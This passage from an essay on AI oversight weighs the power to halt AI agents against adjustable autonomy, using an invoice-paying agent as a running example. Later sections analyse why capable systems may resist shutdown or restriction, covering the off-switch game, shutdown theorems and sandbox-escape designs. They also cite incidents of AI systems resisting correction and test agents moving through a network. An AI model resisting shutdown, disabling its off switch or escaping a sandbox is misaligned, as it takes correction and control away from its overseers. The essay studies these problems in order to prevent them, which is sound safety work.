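$$V(T)=\int_0^T 0.5e^{-0.5t}\,(10-0.25t^2)\,dt+e^{-0.5T}\,(6-0.25T^2)$$

The integral covers the cases in which the manager replies in time. For each moment, it multiplies the chance that she replies then by the value of her decision minus the cost of the delay. The last term covers the cases in which she does not reply within *T* hours, which have a probability of $e^{-0.5T}$. The agent then makes its own decision, and the company bears the cost of the whole wait. The formula simplifies to:

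$$V(T)=8+(T-2)\,e^{-0.5T}$$

Acting at once gives 6, and waiting without limit gives 8. The best plan is to wait up to four hours, which gives about 8.27. While the agent waits, the manager replies at a rate of 0.5 an hour, and her reply improves the decision by 4, so waiting brings an expected gain of 2 an hour. Each hour of delay causes a larger loss than the one before. After four hours the loss reaches 2 an hour, so waiting any longer loses more than it gains. If the hourly loss were constant, there would be no such cutoff, and an agent that was right to ask would be right to keep waiting.

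Most of the benefit in this case comes from asking the manager at all, and the time limit adds only 0.27. The limit matters far more when she is hard to reach. If she is travelling and replies at a rate of 0.1 an hour, waiting indefinitely gives −40. The best limit is then 48 minutes, which gives about 6.2, barely more than acting at once. Scerri and colleagues found a similar danger when they applied their model to Electric Elves. For a small meeting with the user in her office, waiting indefinitely scored −277. Friday scored 14.8 if it decided alone, and 41.9 if it asked first and took the decision back when no answer came.

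The best limit also depends on how bad the agent's own decision might be. If the invoice carried new bank details, the risk of paying a fraudster might make that decision worth −20. If the manager replied at the original rate, the best limit would then be 30 hours, and she would almost certainly answer within that time. If she were travelling, the best limit would be only six hours, and the agent would probably make the decision itself.

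It would do better to allow more time for a reply. Friday could postpone a meeting, and the invoice agent could ask the supplier to release the goods while the company checks the bank details. Scerri and colleagues found that such a delay is most worthwhile when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Extra time makes little difference if the person cannot be reached or would answer promptly anyway.

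The researchers built this kind of planning into a second version of Friday. Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The new version repeated none of the serious mistakes, and when it did err, it typically asked a few minutes too early. Users could also set rules that overrode its calculations. Some rules forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask the user before acting in certain situations. A few users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late and delayed the meeting.

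That record is encouraging, but it comes from mostly low-stakes decisions in a single research group that included the system's designers. The researchers also assumed that a user who replied was right. A finance manager who answers forty questions a day may be wrong, and then a value of 10 overstates what the company gains by asking her. Friday calculated when to ask, so an error in its estimates could leave the user out of a decision she should have made. The users' fixed rules protected them against this, and someone who holds the stopping view would probably trust those rules more than the calculation.

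### Objections to levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force urged the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. The task force thought the armed forces made too little use of autonomy, but it complained that levels draw attention to the computer, when performance depends on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also imply that a vehicle stays at one level throughout a mission, although its operator may delegate some functions while controlling others. According to the task force, Sheridan had meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and others had mistaken them for stages that developers should work through.

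One reply is to set autonomy separately for each task, so that a level can still describe each task even if it cannot describe the whole agent. The task force similarly recommended that designers decide which functions to give the person and which to give the computer, and let the division change between phases of a mission. The invoice agent could pay regular suppliers on its own, ask about new ones, leave disputes to a clerk, and need approval for everything in the last week of the financial year. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on teams of people and AI, reports that recent work on robots treats autonomy in much this way.

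Setting autonomy task by task is a weaker answer to Tsamados and colleagues, who argue that people lose track of a system when they only supervise it. After an investigation of its Patriot missile system, which had a history of friendly fire, the US Army admitted that operators commonly lost awareness of what was in the air. Operators who seldom act can lose their skills and grow complacent, so they intervene badly when they have to. Their organisation may then automate more, which leaves operators with even less practice. If the invoice agent sends the manager only its hardest cases, she may forget what ordinary invoices look like and become worse at judging the hard ones.

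Tsamados and colleagues also note that circumstances change unexpectedly. They discuss a proposal to specify the conditions in which a system may operate and bring in a person whenever it is outside them, but they doubt that anyone can specify those conditions fully in a complex environment. For example, a rule that requires approval for new suppliers will not catch a fraudster who has taken over an existing supplier's email account.

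Manheim and Homewood think these criticisms largely concern a step that levels of autonomy leave out, when a person has to make sense of the situation. Levels describe who decides and who acts, but many of the failures happen before that. If that is right, dividing autonomy into finer levels will not prevent those failures.

### Variable autonomy and meaningful human control

Methnani and colleagues agree that having a person present is not enough. They argue that variable autonomy, another name for adjustable autonomy, can provide "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from debates about autonomous weapons. On the account they adopt, a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant moral reasons in its situation and others can trace its actions to a person who knows about and accepts responsibility for them.

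Methnani and colleagues reason that anyone building a system with variable autonomy must first settle who may take over which decisions, when, and with what information. Once a company has settled those questions, it also knows whom to hold responsible. Their example is the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending algorithm. Customers complained that it gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Apple's representatives could not explain the decisions, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that, under variable autonomy, a particular employee would have had the information and authority to take over a disputed decision.

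A fixed division of labour could have achieved this too, with the algorithm deciding every application and a person hearing every appeal. The Apple Card case therefore supports clear responsibilities more than it supports changing a system's autonomy during use. The case for changing autonomy is stronger when the same machine needs close direction at one moment and independence at the next, as in firefighting. Rotterdam's fire department already sends robots into places too dangerous for its crews. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024) argues that such robots must vary their autonomy to work well with people, who remain morally responsible for what the robots do.

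Manheim and Homewood think variable autonomy may be useful when a person can understand the situation and judge it quickly enough. The finance manager may have hours to consider a disputed invoice, but only seconds if the agent alerts her to a suspicious payment partway through a batch. In the second case, a lower payment limit she set the week before would probably protect the company better than the chance to take over.

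## The argument that the power to halt comes first

Someone who holds the stopping view can agree that companies should set limits for their AI systems and review their records, but will say that they should secure a halt before doing either. The argument for that order has four premises:

1. People who grant an AI system autonomy will fail to foresee some of the ways it can go wrong.
2. Halting a system takes less knowledge than steering it.
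3. A halt keeps every other correction possible.
4. People can test a halt in advance and make a named person responsible for it.

The conclusion is that, whatever else oversight does, it must first secure the power to halt.

### Failures nobody foresaw

The finance manager limits the size of the invoice agent's payments because she has thought about large mistakes. She may not have thought about the agent emailing one supplier's prices to another. A payment limit would not prevent that, but switching the agent off would stop it.

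DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes a failure that is harder to spot. A laboratory asks an agent to fix a physics simulation that keeps crashing. The agent could make it finish by accepting less accurate results or by removing the check that revealed the problem, but either would hide evidence the scientists need. An off switch would not help, because the job would seem to have succeeded and no one would have a reason to halt it. DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. This rule would restrict the agent's authority from the start.

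Other failures are obvious but too fast. If the invoice agent starts making wrong payments at a steady rate, the most the company can lose before a halt is:

$$L = r \times m \times t$$

Here *r* is the number of payments per minute, *m* is the largest payment allowed, and *t* is the number of minutes until someone halts the agent. Ten payments a minute of up to €5,000 each could cost €1.5 million in half an hour. Halting the agent in fifteen minutes would halve that loss, while a limit of €500 per payment would cut it by nine-tenths. But even with the lower limit, the loss would keep growing until someone stopped the payments or the agent reached a cap on their total.

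An automatic halt can act faster than a person. John McDermid, writing for the University of York, gives the example of computerised stock markets, which suspend trading in a share when its value leaves a set range. OpenAI also aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. However, someone has to choose the range or define a severe issue, so automatic halts work best against failures that people foresaw.

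For the rest, the company needs a person who has time to react. Perez suggests requiring a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. He would require this only for actions whose possible harm justifies the wait. If the bank held payments to new accounts overnight, the manager could still block a fraud she noticed the next morning. A halt is therefore a good defence against unforeseen failures only if the company has also limited how much the agent can do before anyone reacts.

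### How much knowledge a halt takes

A manager who sees a payment to an unfamiliar bank account can halt the agent before she knows whether it misread an invoice or a fraudster deceived it. Steering the agent takes more knowledge than halting it. In DeBardeleben's simulation, a person has to understand the physics to correct the agent's settings, but only has to suspect that something is wrong to end the job.

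Process plants are the obvious counterexample, because shutting one down in the wrong order can release the chemicals it contains. An AI system that controlled an electricity grid would raise a similar problem. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so something else would have to take over as soon as the system stopped.

A supporter of the stopping view can reply that engineers do most of this thinking beforehand, when they design a plant's automatic shutdown system. Perez notes that in a common design even a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe state. An operator can then start a safe shutdown without working out the sequence during an emergency.

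This reply supports a narrower premise, that people need little knowledge when they halt a system if they put enough knowledge into designing the halt. The same is true of a payment limit, which works even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. Halting therefore has a clear advantage over steering a system as it runs, but not over limits set beforehand.

Sometimes nobody has the time or knowledge to intervene. McDermid says people then exercise control by deciding whether to let the system operate at all, and need enough evidence beforehand that it will shut itself down or reach a safe state. That is a decision about how much autonomy to grant, so in these cases the delegation view seems right to put that decision before the power to halt.

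### What a halt leaves open

After halting the agent, the manager can still lower its limits, replace it or switch it back on. If she leaves it running while she investigates, it may spend money she cannot recover or overwrite the records she needs.

Halting an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Perez imagines an investment agent that sells its owner's holdings faster than he can read the confirmations. Stopping it leaves him with trades that are slow and costly to unwind. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After someone halts the agent, the plants still need days to recover. A supporter of the stopping view can fairly answer that the premise is about the corrections that are still possible after a halt, and that halting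 later would have left fewer.

A more serious objection is that a halt can remove options. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so the harm outlasted the halt. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that shutting down AI systems could disrupt daily work around the world, and that organisations need a plan for it. If the company no longer employs anyone who can process invoices, it could lose some of its suppliers after a week without the agent.

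Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum service during such an interruption, for example enough to triage patients or authorise payments. A halt would keep most options open if that fallback existed; otherwise, a restriction may keep more of them open. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the recall consisted of a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every affected car stayed on the road.

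### Testing the switch and naming its holder

The company can test its off switch by cutting the agent's access every few months and checking that no payment goes out. Testing every adjustment would be much harder, because an agent with ten settings, each with three possible values, has 59,049 combinations.

A successful drill is only weak evidence about a real emergency, because a switch that works in a drill may fail in the middle of a batch. Attackers can also target the shutdown mechanism. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

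The company also has to notice that something is wrong, which is harder to test than the switch. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten.

Giving someone the power to halt a system does not ensure that they will use it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but research that Perez cites found that they do so only about 3% of the time. On June 27, 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in came to light, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents being tested. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop.

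People are more reluctant to stop a system they depend on. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" to build. But he thinks companies have little incentive to use one, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors. A manager who depends on the agent may be equally unwilling to lower its limits, so reluctance is a problem for both views, though it is worst when the only choice is between stopping everything and doing nothing.

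Making a halt easier to use also makes it easier to misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. An employee who can stop the invoice agent could delay a supplier's payment out of spite, and a government could use a power over AI models to punish a company. For government orders, Perez recommends written reasons, an expiry date and prompt review. A company could similarly let anyone in the finance department stop the agent for an hour but require two managers to extend the stop. A malicious halt would then do little damage, and an honest employee could still act at once.

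### A halt as the lowest setting

If suitably narrowed, these premises make a good case against running an agent that nobody can halt, but they do not show that halting is the purpose of oversight. The power to halt an agent can be necessary before it runs even if most oversight consists of other work.

Someone who holds the delegation view can go further and argue that a halt is only the lowest setting of adjustable autonomy. If the manager can set the agent's autonomy anywhere from zero to ten, she can halt it by choosing zero, so every argument for the power to halt is also an argument for adjustable autonomy. DeBardeleben defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty once people have assessed and bounded the risk. He notes that the controls that bound the risk all come in degrees. For example, an agent can have more or fewer tools, and approval can start at a higher or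 lower threshold. On the delegation view, tightening every control as far as possible halts the agent.

One reply is that a setting governs what the agent may do next, while a halt also has to deal with what the agent has already started. For example, a payment limit of zero does not stop a sub-agent from promising payment to a supplier. But this shows only that the company needs to adjust more than the payment limit.

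A better reply is that the reduction also works in reverse. Lowering the limit from €5,000 to €500 halts every payment between those amounts. The narrow kill switches that Feldgoise and colleagues describe, such as blocking a single network address, can also count as restrictions. Someone who holds the stopping view could therefore describe any tightening of autonomy as a partial halt.

That description does not cover increases, because no combination of halts can raise the payment limit. The power to adjust is therefore wider than the power to halt, but it is not necessarily more important, since a wider power may include parts that matter much less than others. One way to compare the two powers is to imagine having each without the other.

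### Two imagined agents

Suppose one company can switch off its invoice agent but cannot restrict it, so the agent either has full authority or does nothing. A second company can restrict its agent's suppliers, hours and payment sizes, but cannot switch it off. Even at its tightest setting, this second agent can pay any supplier up to €50 at a time.

Both agents begin to misread invoices in foreign currencies, which make up 5% of the total. The second company gives those invoices to a clerk and lets the agent handle the rest. The first company has to stop all payments or accept the errors. If the errors cost less than a shutdown, it will probably accept them and use its off switch only in the worst cases.

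Suppose a fraudster takes control of both agents. The first company switches its agent off. The second lowers the limit to €50, but at ten payments a minute it still loses €720,000 a day. It could cut the loss to €50 a day by also capping the daily total. But the fraudster might instead use the agent to collect other suppliers' bank details, which no payment limit would prevent.

Which company is better off depends on how bad the worst failure could be and how well the limits on its agent cover that failure. The ability to restrict an agent is probably worth more than an off switch when the agent can only do small, measurable harm, and less when it could do great harm in a way nobody has thought of.

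Few people on either side would be content with either of these agents. A supporter of the delegation view would want the second company's settings to go down to zero. A supporter of the stopping view should want the first company to have a milder option than full shutdown, so that its manager would intervene sooner. OpenAI strengthened both kinds of control after the Hugging Face incident. Besides its new rule for pausing, it announced more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and more control over access to its models' weights, the files that contain a trained model.

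### Default, burden of proof and authority

If both sides want the power to halt AI systems and the power to adjust their autonomy, they still have to settle what happens when nobody acts, who has to prove what, and whose decision prevails.

An ordinary off switch leaves a system running until someone uses it. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told Hall about the opposite arrangement, in which each chip in a data centre would need to receive a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none came. Victorian railways had a similar default. A driver who heard a warning charge explode had to stop and treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger. Perez points out that an arrangement like Nitzberg's is only as good as the evidence for sending each message and the person who decides whether to send it.

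Such a system is both a halt and a repeated grant of permission, so either side could support it, though they would probably set it differently. If the manager misses a monthly review because she is ill, supporters of the stopping view would favour letting the agent's permission lapse, while supporters of the delegation view might lower its payment limit until she returns.

The burden of proof for stopping a system can matter as much as the power to stop it. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether an alert justified stopping the test. Under a rule the company adopted later, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false.

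Public authorities face the same choice. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established why two of the planes had crashed. By contrast, the judge who blocked the first deepwater drilling moratorium criticised the government for assuming every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

DeBardeleben applies a burden of proof earlier, when people grant autonomy. He argues that the case for trusting an agent must strengthen as its actions become more consequential and harder to undo. An assistant that only summarises logs needs little evidence in its favour, while one that changes a simulation's inputs needs much more. His approach is compatible with OpenAI's rule, because a company can demand evidence before it widens an agent's autonomy and again before it lets the agent continue after an alarm.

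The two views can disagree about who has authority over an agent. Many people can be given the power to halt it, because using that power takes little knowledge, but only someone who has studied the agent's record can sensibly set its limits. Suppose a clerk stops the agent and the manager says its record is too good to justify the interruption. On the stopping view, the clerk's decision should stand until someone shows that the agent is safe, whereas on the delegation view, the manager's reading of the evidence should carry more weight.

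### What stopped AI systems in reported incidents

Perez has studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his method and analysed the other 1,400.

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Each model worked without access to the other's answers. Perez settled disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance and judged some cases himself. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

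In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms or cloud providers, and only 32 from mechanisms built into the system.

The definition of a stop affects these numbers. A shopping mall that withdrew its security robots days after one knocked into a child does not count as having stopped them, because the harm was already over, but Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian does count. The two models' answers about what stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents. Perez also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or important, and changed the classifications of five. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, the share without a stop was still 83%,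 so differences between their classifications do not explain the result.

Perez then asked why nobody had stopped the other 972 systems. He found that all of them could have been stopped in principle. In 340 cases, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, legal authority to use or require a technically possible stop was missing more often (506 cases) than the technology itself (126). The reverse is true for physical harm and for agentic systems, among which Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots.

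| Type of harm or system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

These results are less certain than the overall rate of stopping. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, and their agreement scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They often disagreed about companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to do so. When no other rule settled such a case, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, so the count of 340 may be too high.

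The finding about legal authority also depends on how Perez treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. His rule was to classify these harms as legal gaps, because he judged that the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

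The reversal for agentic systems rests on few cases. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents like the one that pays invoices. The models were also less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was.

### What each view can claim from the incidents

Supporters of the stopping view can claim that no one interrupted most of the reported harms. With machines that act in the physical world, people often had no means of interrupting them, and supporters argue that companies should secure those means first. The 340 unused stops also suggest that companies should decide in advance who must act and when. But the database is a poor guide to how often halts succeed, because a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to be reported as an incident.

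Supporters of the delegation view can point out that institutions stopped far more systems than built-in switches did, and that many of the harms required a decision about permission. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, influenced bail and sentencing for years after journalists and litigants challenged its accuracy and racial bias. According to Perez, no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it. A body that could review its use might have restricted or ended it. However, the study cannot show whether restrictions work better than halts, because it does not count a later software patch as a stop, whether or not the patch solved the problem.

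Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped or corrected. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case shows how a more capable system would respond if it understood that people were trying to switch it off.

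## Whether a capable system will accept being stopped or restricted

Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. The invoice agent, for example, can't pay anyone after the manager switches it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*).

A lower spending limit gives the agent a similar reason to resist. If the manager reduces the amount it can pay without her approval from €5,000 to €500, a €3,000 invoice may go unpaid because she is away on the day it is due. The agent can still pay small invoices, so the limit hinders its work less than a shutdown would, but it hinders it in the same way. Both views of oversight therefore depend on corrigibility.

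In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out the conditions for an AI system to be corrigible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists them: the system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. The first condition applies to lowering the system's payment limit as well as to turning it off.

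*Human Control* (2023) argues that getting systems to accept shutdown is probably the key to getting them to accept corrections in general, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist anything further. A restricted agent is still running, so its manager needs it to accept the next restriction too. In this respect, the delegation view requires more of a system than the stopping view does.

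The argument from goals shows only that a system has some reason to stay on. Thorstad points out that a system may have several goals, and one could be to respect people's wishes. If an agent wants both to pay suppliers and to do as the manager asks, it may have more reason to stop than to continue when the manager asks it to stop.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to show that trained systems would probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. They start with any set of rewards that would make shutting down the best choice in such a situation. They then swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state that the system can keep returning to. If the system cares enough about the distant future, it now does better by staying on. Each such state gives another set of rewards that favours staying on, so if training leaves all these sets equally likely, few of the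 systems it could produce would choose to shut down.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because current models apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, an invoice agent that has learned to stop when told to during a batch of domestic payments will probably also do so during a batch of foreign payments.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain what *U* is. It can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

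A human who knows *U* and chooses perfectly will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting for her is then worth the average of *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Compared with acting at once, the robot gains:

$$E[\max(U,0)]-E[U]=E[\max(-U,0)]$$

The right-hand side is the average loss she prevents, which cannot be negative. If the action has any chance of being harmful, the robot does strictly better by waiting than by acting.

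Suppose the invoice agent is deciding whether to pay a disputed bill. It believes that paying is worth 1 on average to the company, in thousands of euros, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. There is then a 31% chance that paying would be a mistake. Acting at once is worth 1. Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth:

$$E[\max(U,0)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)=0.6915+0.7041\approx1.40$$

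*μ* is the mean, *σ* is the standard deviation, *Φ* is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value, and *φ* is that variable's density at the same value. The agent gains about 0.40 by asking.

A real manager makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice at random with probability *e*, she allows only the bad payments in those cases and blocks the good ones, which is worth −0.396 on average. The value of deferring becomes:

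$$V(e)=1.396(1-e)-0.396e\approx1.40-1.79e$$

This is more than 1 only if the overseer errs less than about 22% of the time. If the agent is more certain, the overseer must err even less often. In the table, the mean stays at 1 and only the agent's uncertainty varies.

| Standard deviation | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Gain over acting at once | Error rate above which deferring loses |
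|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.15 | 35% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent is almost sure that paying is right, so even a very good overseer is more likely to block a good payment than to catch a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

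Random error is a pessimistic assumption, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an overseer who errs mostly when the choice matters little, which gives the robot more reason to defer to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

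As in the game, the invoice agent proposes an action and waits whenever a payment exceeds its limit, so the game also describes how the agent would regard a lower limit. The result is awkward for the delegation view, because as the agent learns what the manager wants, it becomes more certain and gains less by asking her. If she then lowers its limit because of a new kind of fraud, an agent with a long and successful record may have the least reason of its own to accept the change.

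Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their game learns only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

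The overseer may also know less than the system does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the system may then avoid shutdown even when the overseer is perfectly rational, because she may stop an action she would have allowed if she had seen what the system saw.

More seriously, the agent's willingness to defer depends on whether it correctly understands the goals of the person it serves. If its designers misdescribed those goals, it may be confidently wrong about them and so ignore her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that can override the system even if its designers have made large mistakes elsewhere. The system should also have no incentive to remove the module.

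### Learning from interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how interruptions affect a system that is still learning. If the manager stops the invoice agent whenever it begins a batch of foreign payments, the agent might learn that foreign invoices bring little reward and start to neglect them. It might also learn to avoid whatever makes her interrupt.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change forced on the system's behaviour. According to a summary by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the paper shows that systems using "off-policy" learning can still learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered. Off-policy methods estimate the value of the best behaviour even while the system is doing something else. The result also requires limits on how often interruptions occur.

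This means that a system can be interrupted without learning to avoid interruptions. A system that already understands its off switch might still interfere with it, which is the problem the off-switch game models.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether anyone could design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem says that an agent able to influence whether the button is pressed will try to do so unless it is exactly indifferent between what it expects to happen with and without a press. It will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one.

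Thorstad sets out six assumptions behind the theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Moving probability between outcomes it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans ahead by predicting what it would choose later.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

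*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises a further result that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Suppose the invoice agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and paying another 100 invoices. If it cares about paying invoices at all, it will prefer paying 101 to shutting down, and by the first theorem it will then try to prevent the shutdown. To avoid this, it would have to remain indifferent after every small change in its work.

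Thorstad thinks the sixth assumption fails once someone asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, when the manager tells the agent to stop, the agent learns that she may have seen a danger, and continuing now means ignoring her. An agent that cares about her wishes would not treat stopping and continuing as equal just because they led to the same payments.

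Thornley has argued that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this particular aversion only if the agent otherwise has little regard for what people want. The theorems therefore apply most strongly to a system that pursues only its task. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such systems.

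### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose changing how the agent ranks its options. If the agent simply gets a bonus for obeying a stop command, it will disobey whenever its remaining work is worth more than the bonus. With a bonus of 100 and each invoice paid worth 1, the agent will obey when it has 50 invoices left but not when it has 150. Raising the bonus to 1,000 only raises that threshold. An infinite bonus makes every plan that earns it worth infinity, so the agent cannot rank those plans from good to bad.

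The proposed solution is a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the manager's instruction about shutting down, and uses the value of the work only to break ties. No number of invoices can then outweigh a command to stop. If the manager wants the agent to keep running, shutting itself down ranks last, so the agent has no reason to cause a shutdown either.

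Designers would probably have to build this ranking in. Benavoli and colleagues show that a system may fail to learn it from examples of people's choices, for instance if the examples do not record whether the person wanted a shutdown. They also assume that the command is clear and that the surroundings can cope with the halt, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot that switches off. If the surroundings cannot cope, the agent would still obey promptly but might leave the company with a half-finished batch.

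The same ranking could enforce some restrictions. "Pay nothing above €500 without approval" is as clear as "stop", but "be more careful with new suppliers" is not. Benavoli and colleagues warn that absolute priority causes problems when a rule is vague or its results are uncertain. A car with an absolute rule against killing anyone might never drive, since every journey carries some risk. Absolute priority therefore suits halts and fixed limits better than the finer judgements that supporters of the delegation view want an agent to accept.

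*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks deference to people and access to the off switch above the task. It also shows that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent that obeys every order to stop may still do more harm than good before it receives one.

### Indifference to how long the agent runs

Thornley proposes making the agent compare only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer making 60 correct payments in an hour to making 50, but it would have no preference between running for one hour and running for three, so it would gain nothing by delaying a shutdown.

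Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid games to behave this way. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and chose almost at random between shorter and longer games. Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worthwhile. In one of his examples, an agent can collect more coins by extending a game from two moves to five, but a neutral agent does so only about half the time, however many coins are available. An invoice agent like this might not ask for an extension when its access was about to expire with fifty bills unpaid.

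### Systems whose main goal is shutdown

Conitzer explores a stranger idea that earlier writers had also proposed. If a system's goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown, its designers could make shutdown its main goal and the useful work its second choice.

The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The designers would make the inner one weak enough that any capability they considered dangerous would also let the system escape it. They would place a simple shutdown button between the inner sandbox and the much stronger outer one. A dangerously capable system would reach the button, press it and shut down, while one too weak to reach it would continue its work.

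Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would keep people from ever building a dangerous system, if four things are true:

- For every dangerous set of capabilities, some lower set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system with capabilities between those two levels before they build the dangerous one.
- That system immediately escapes the inner sandbox and presses the button.
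- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

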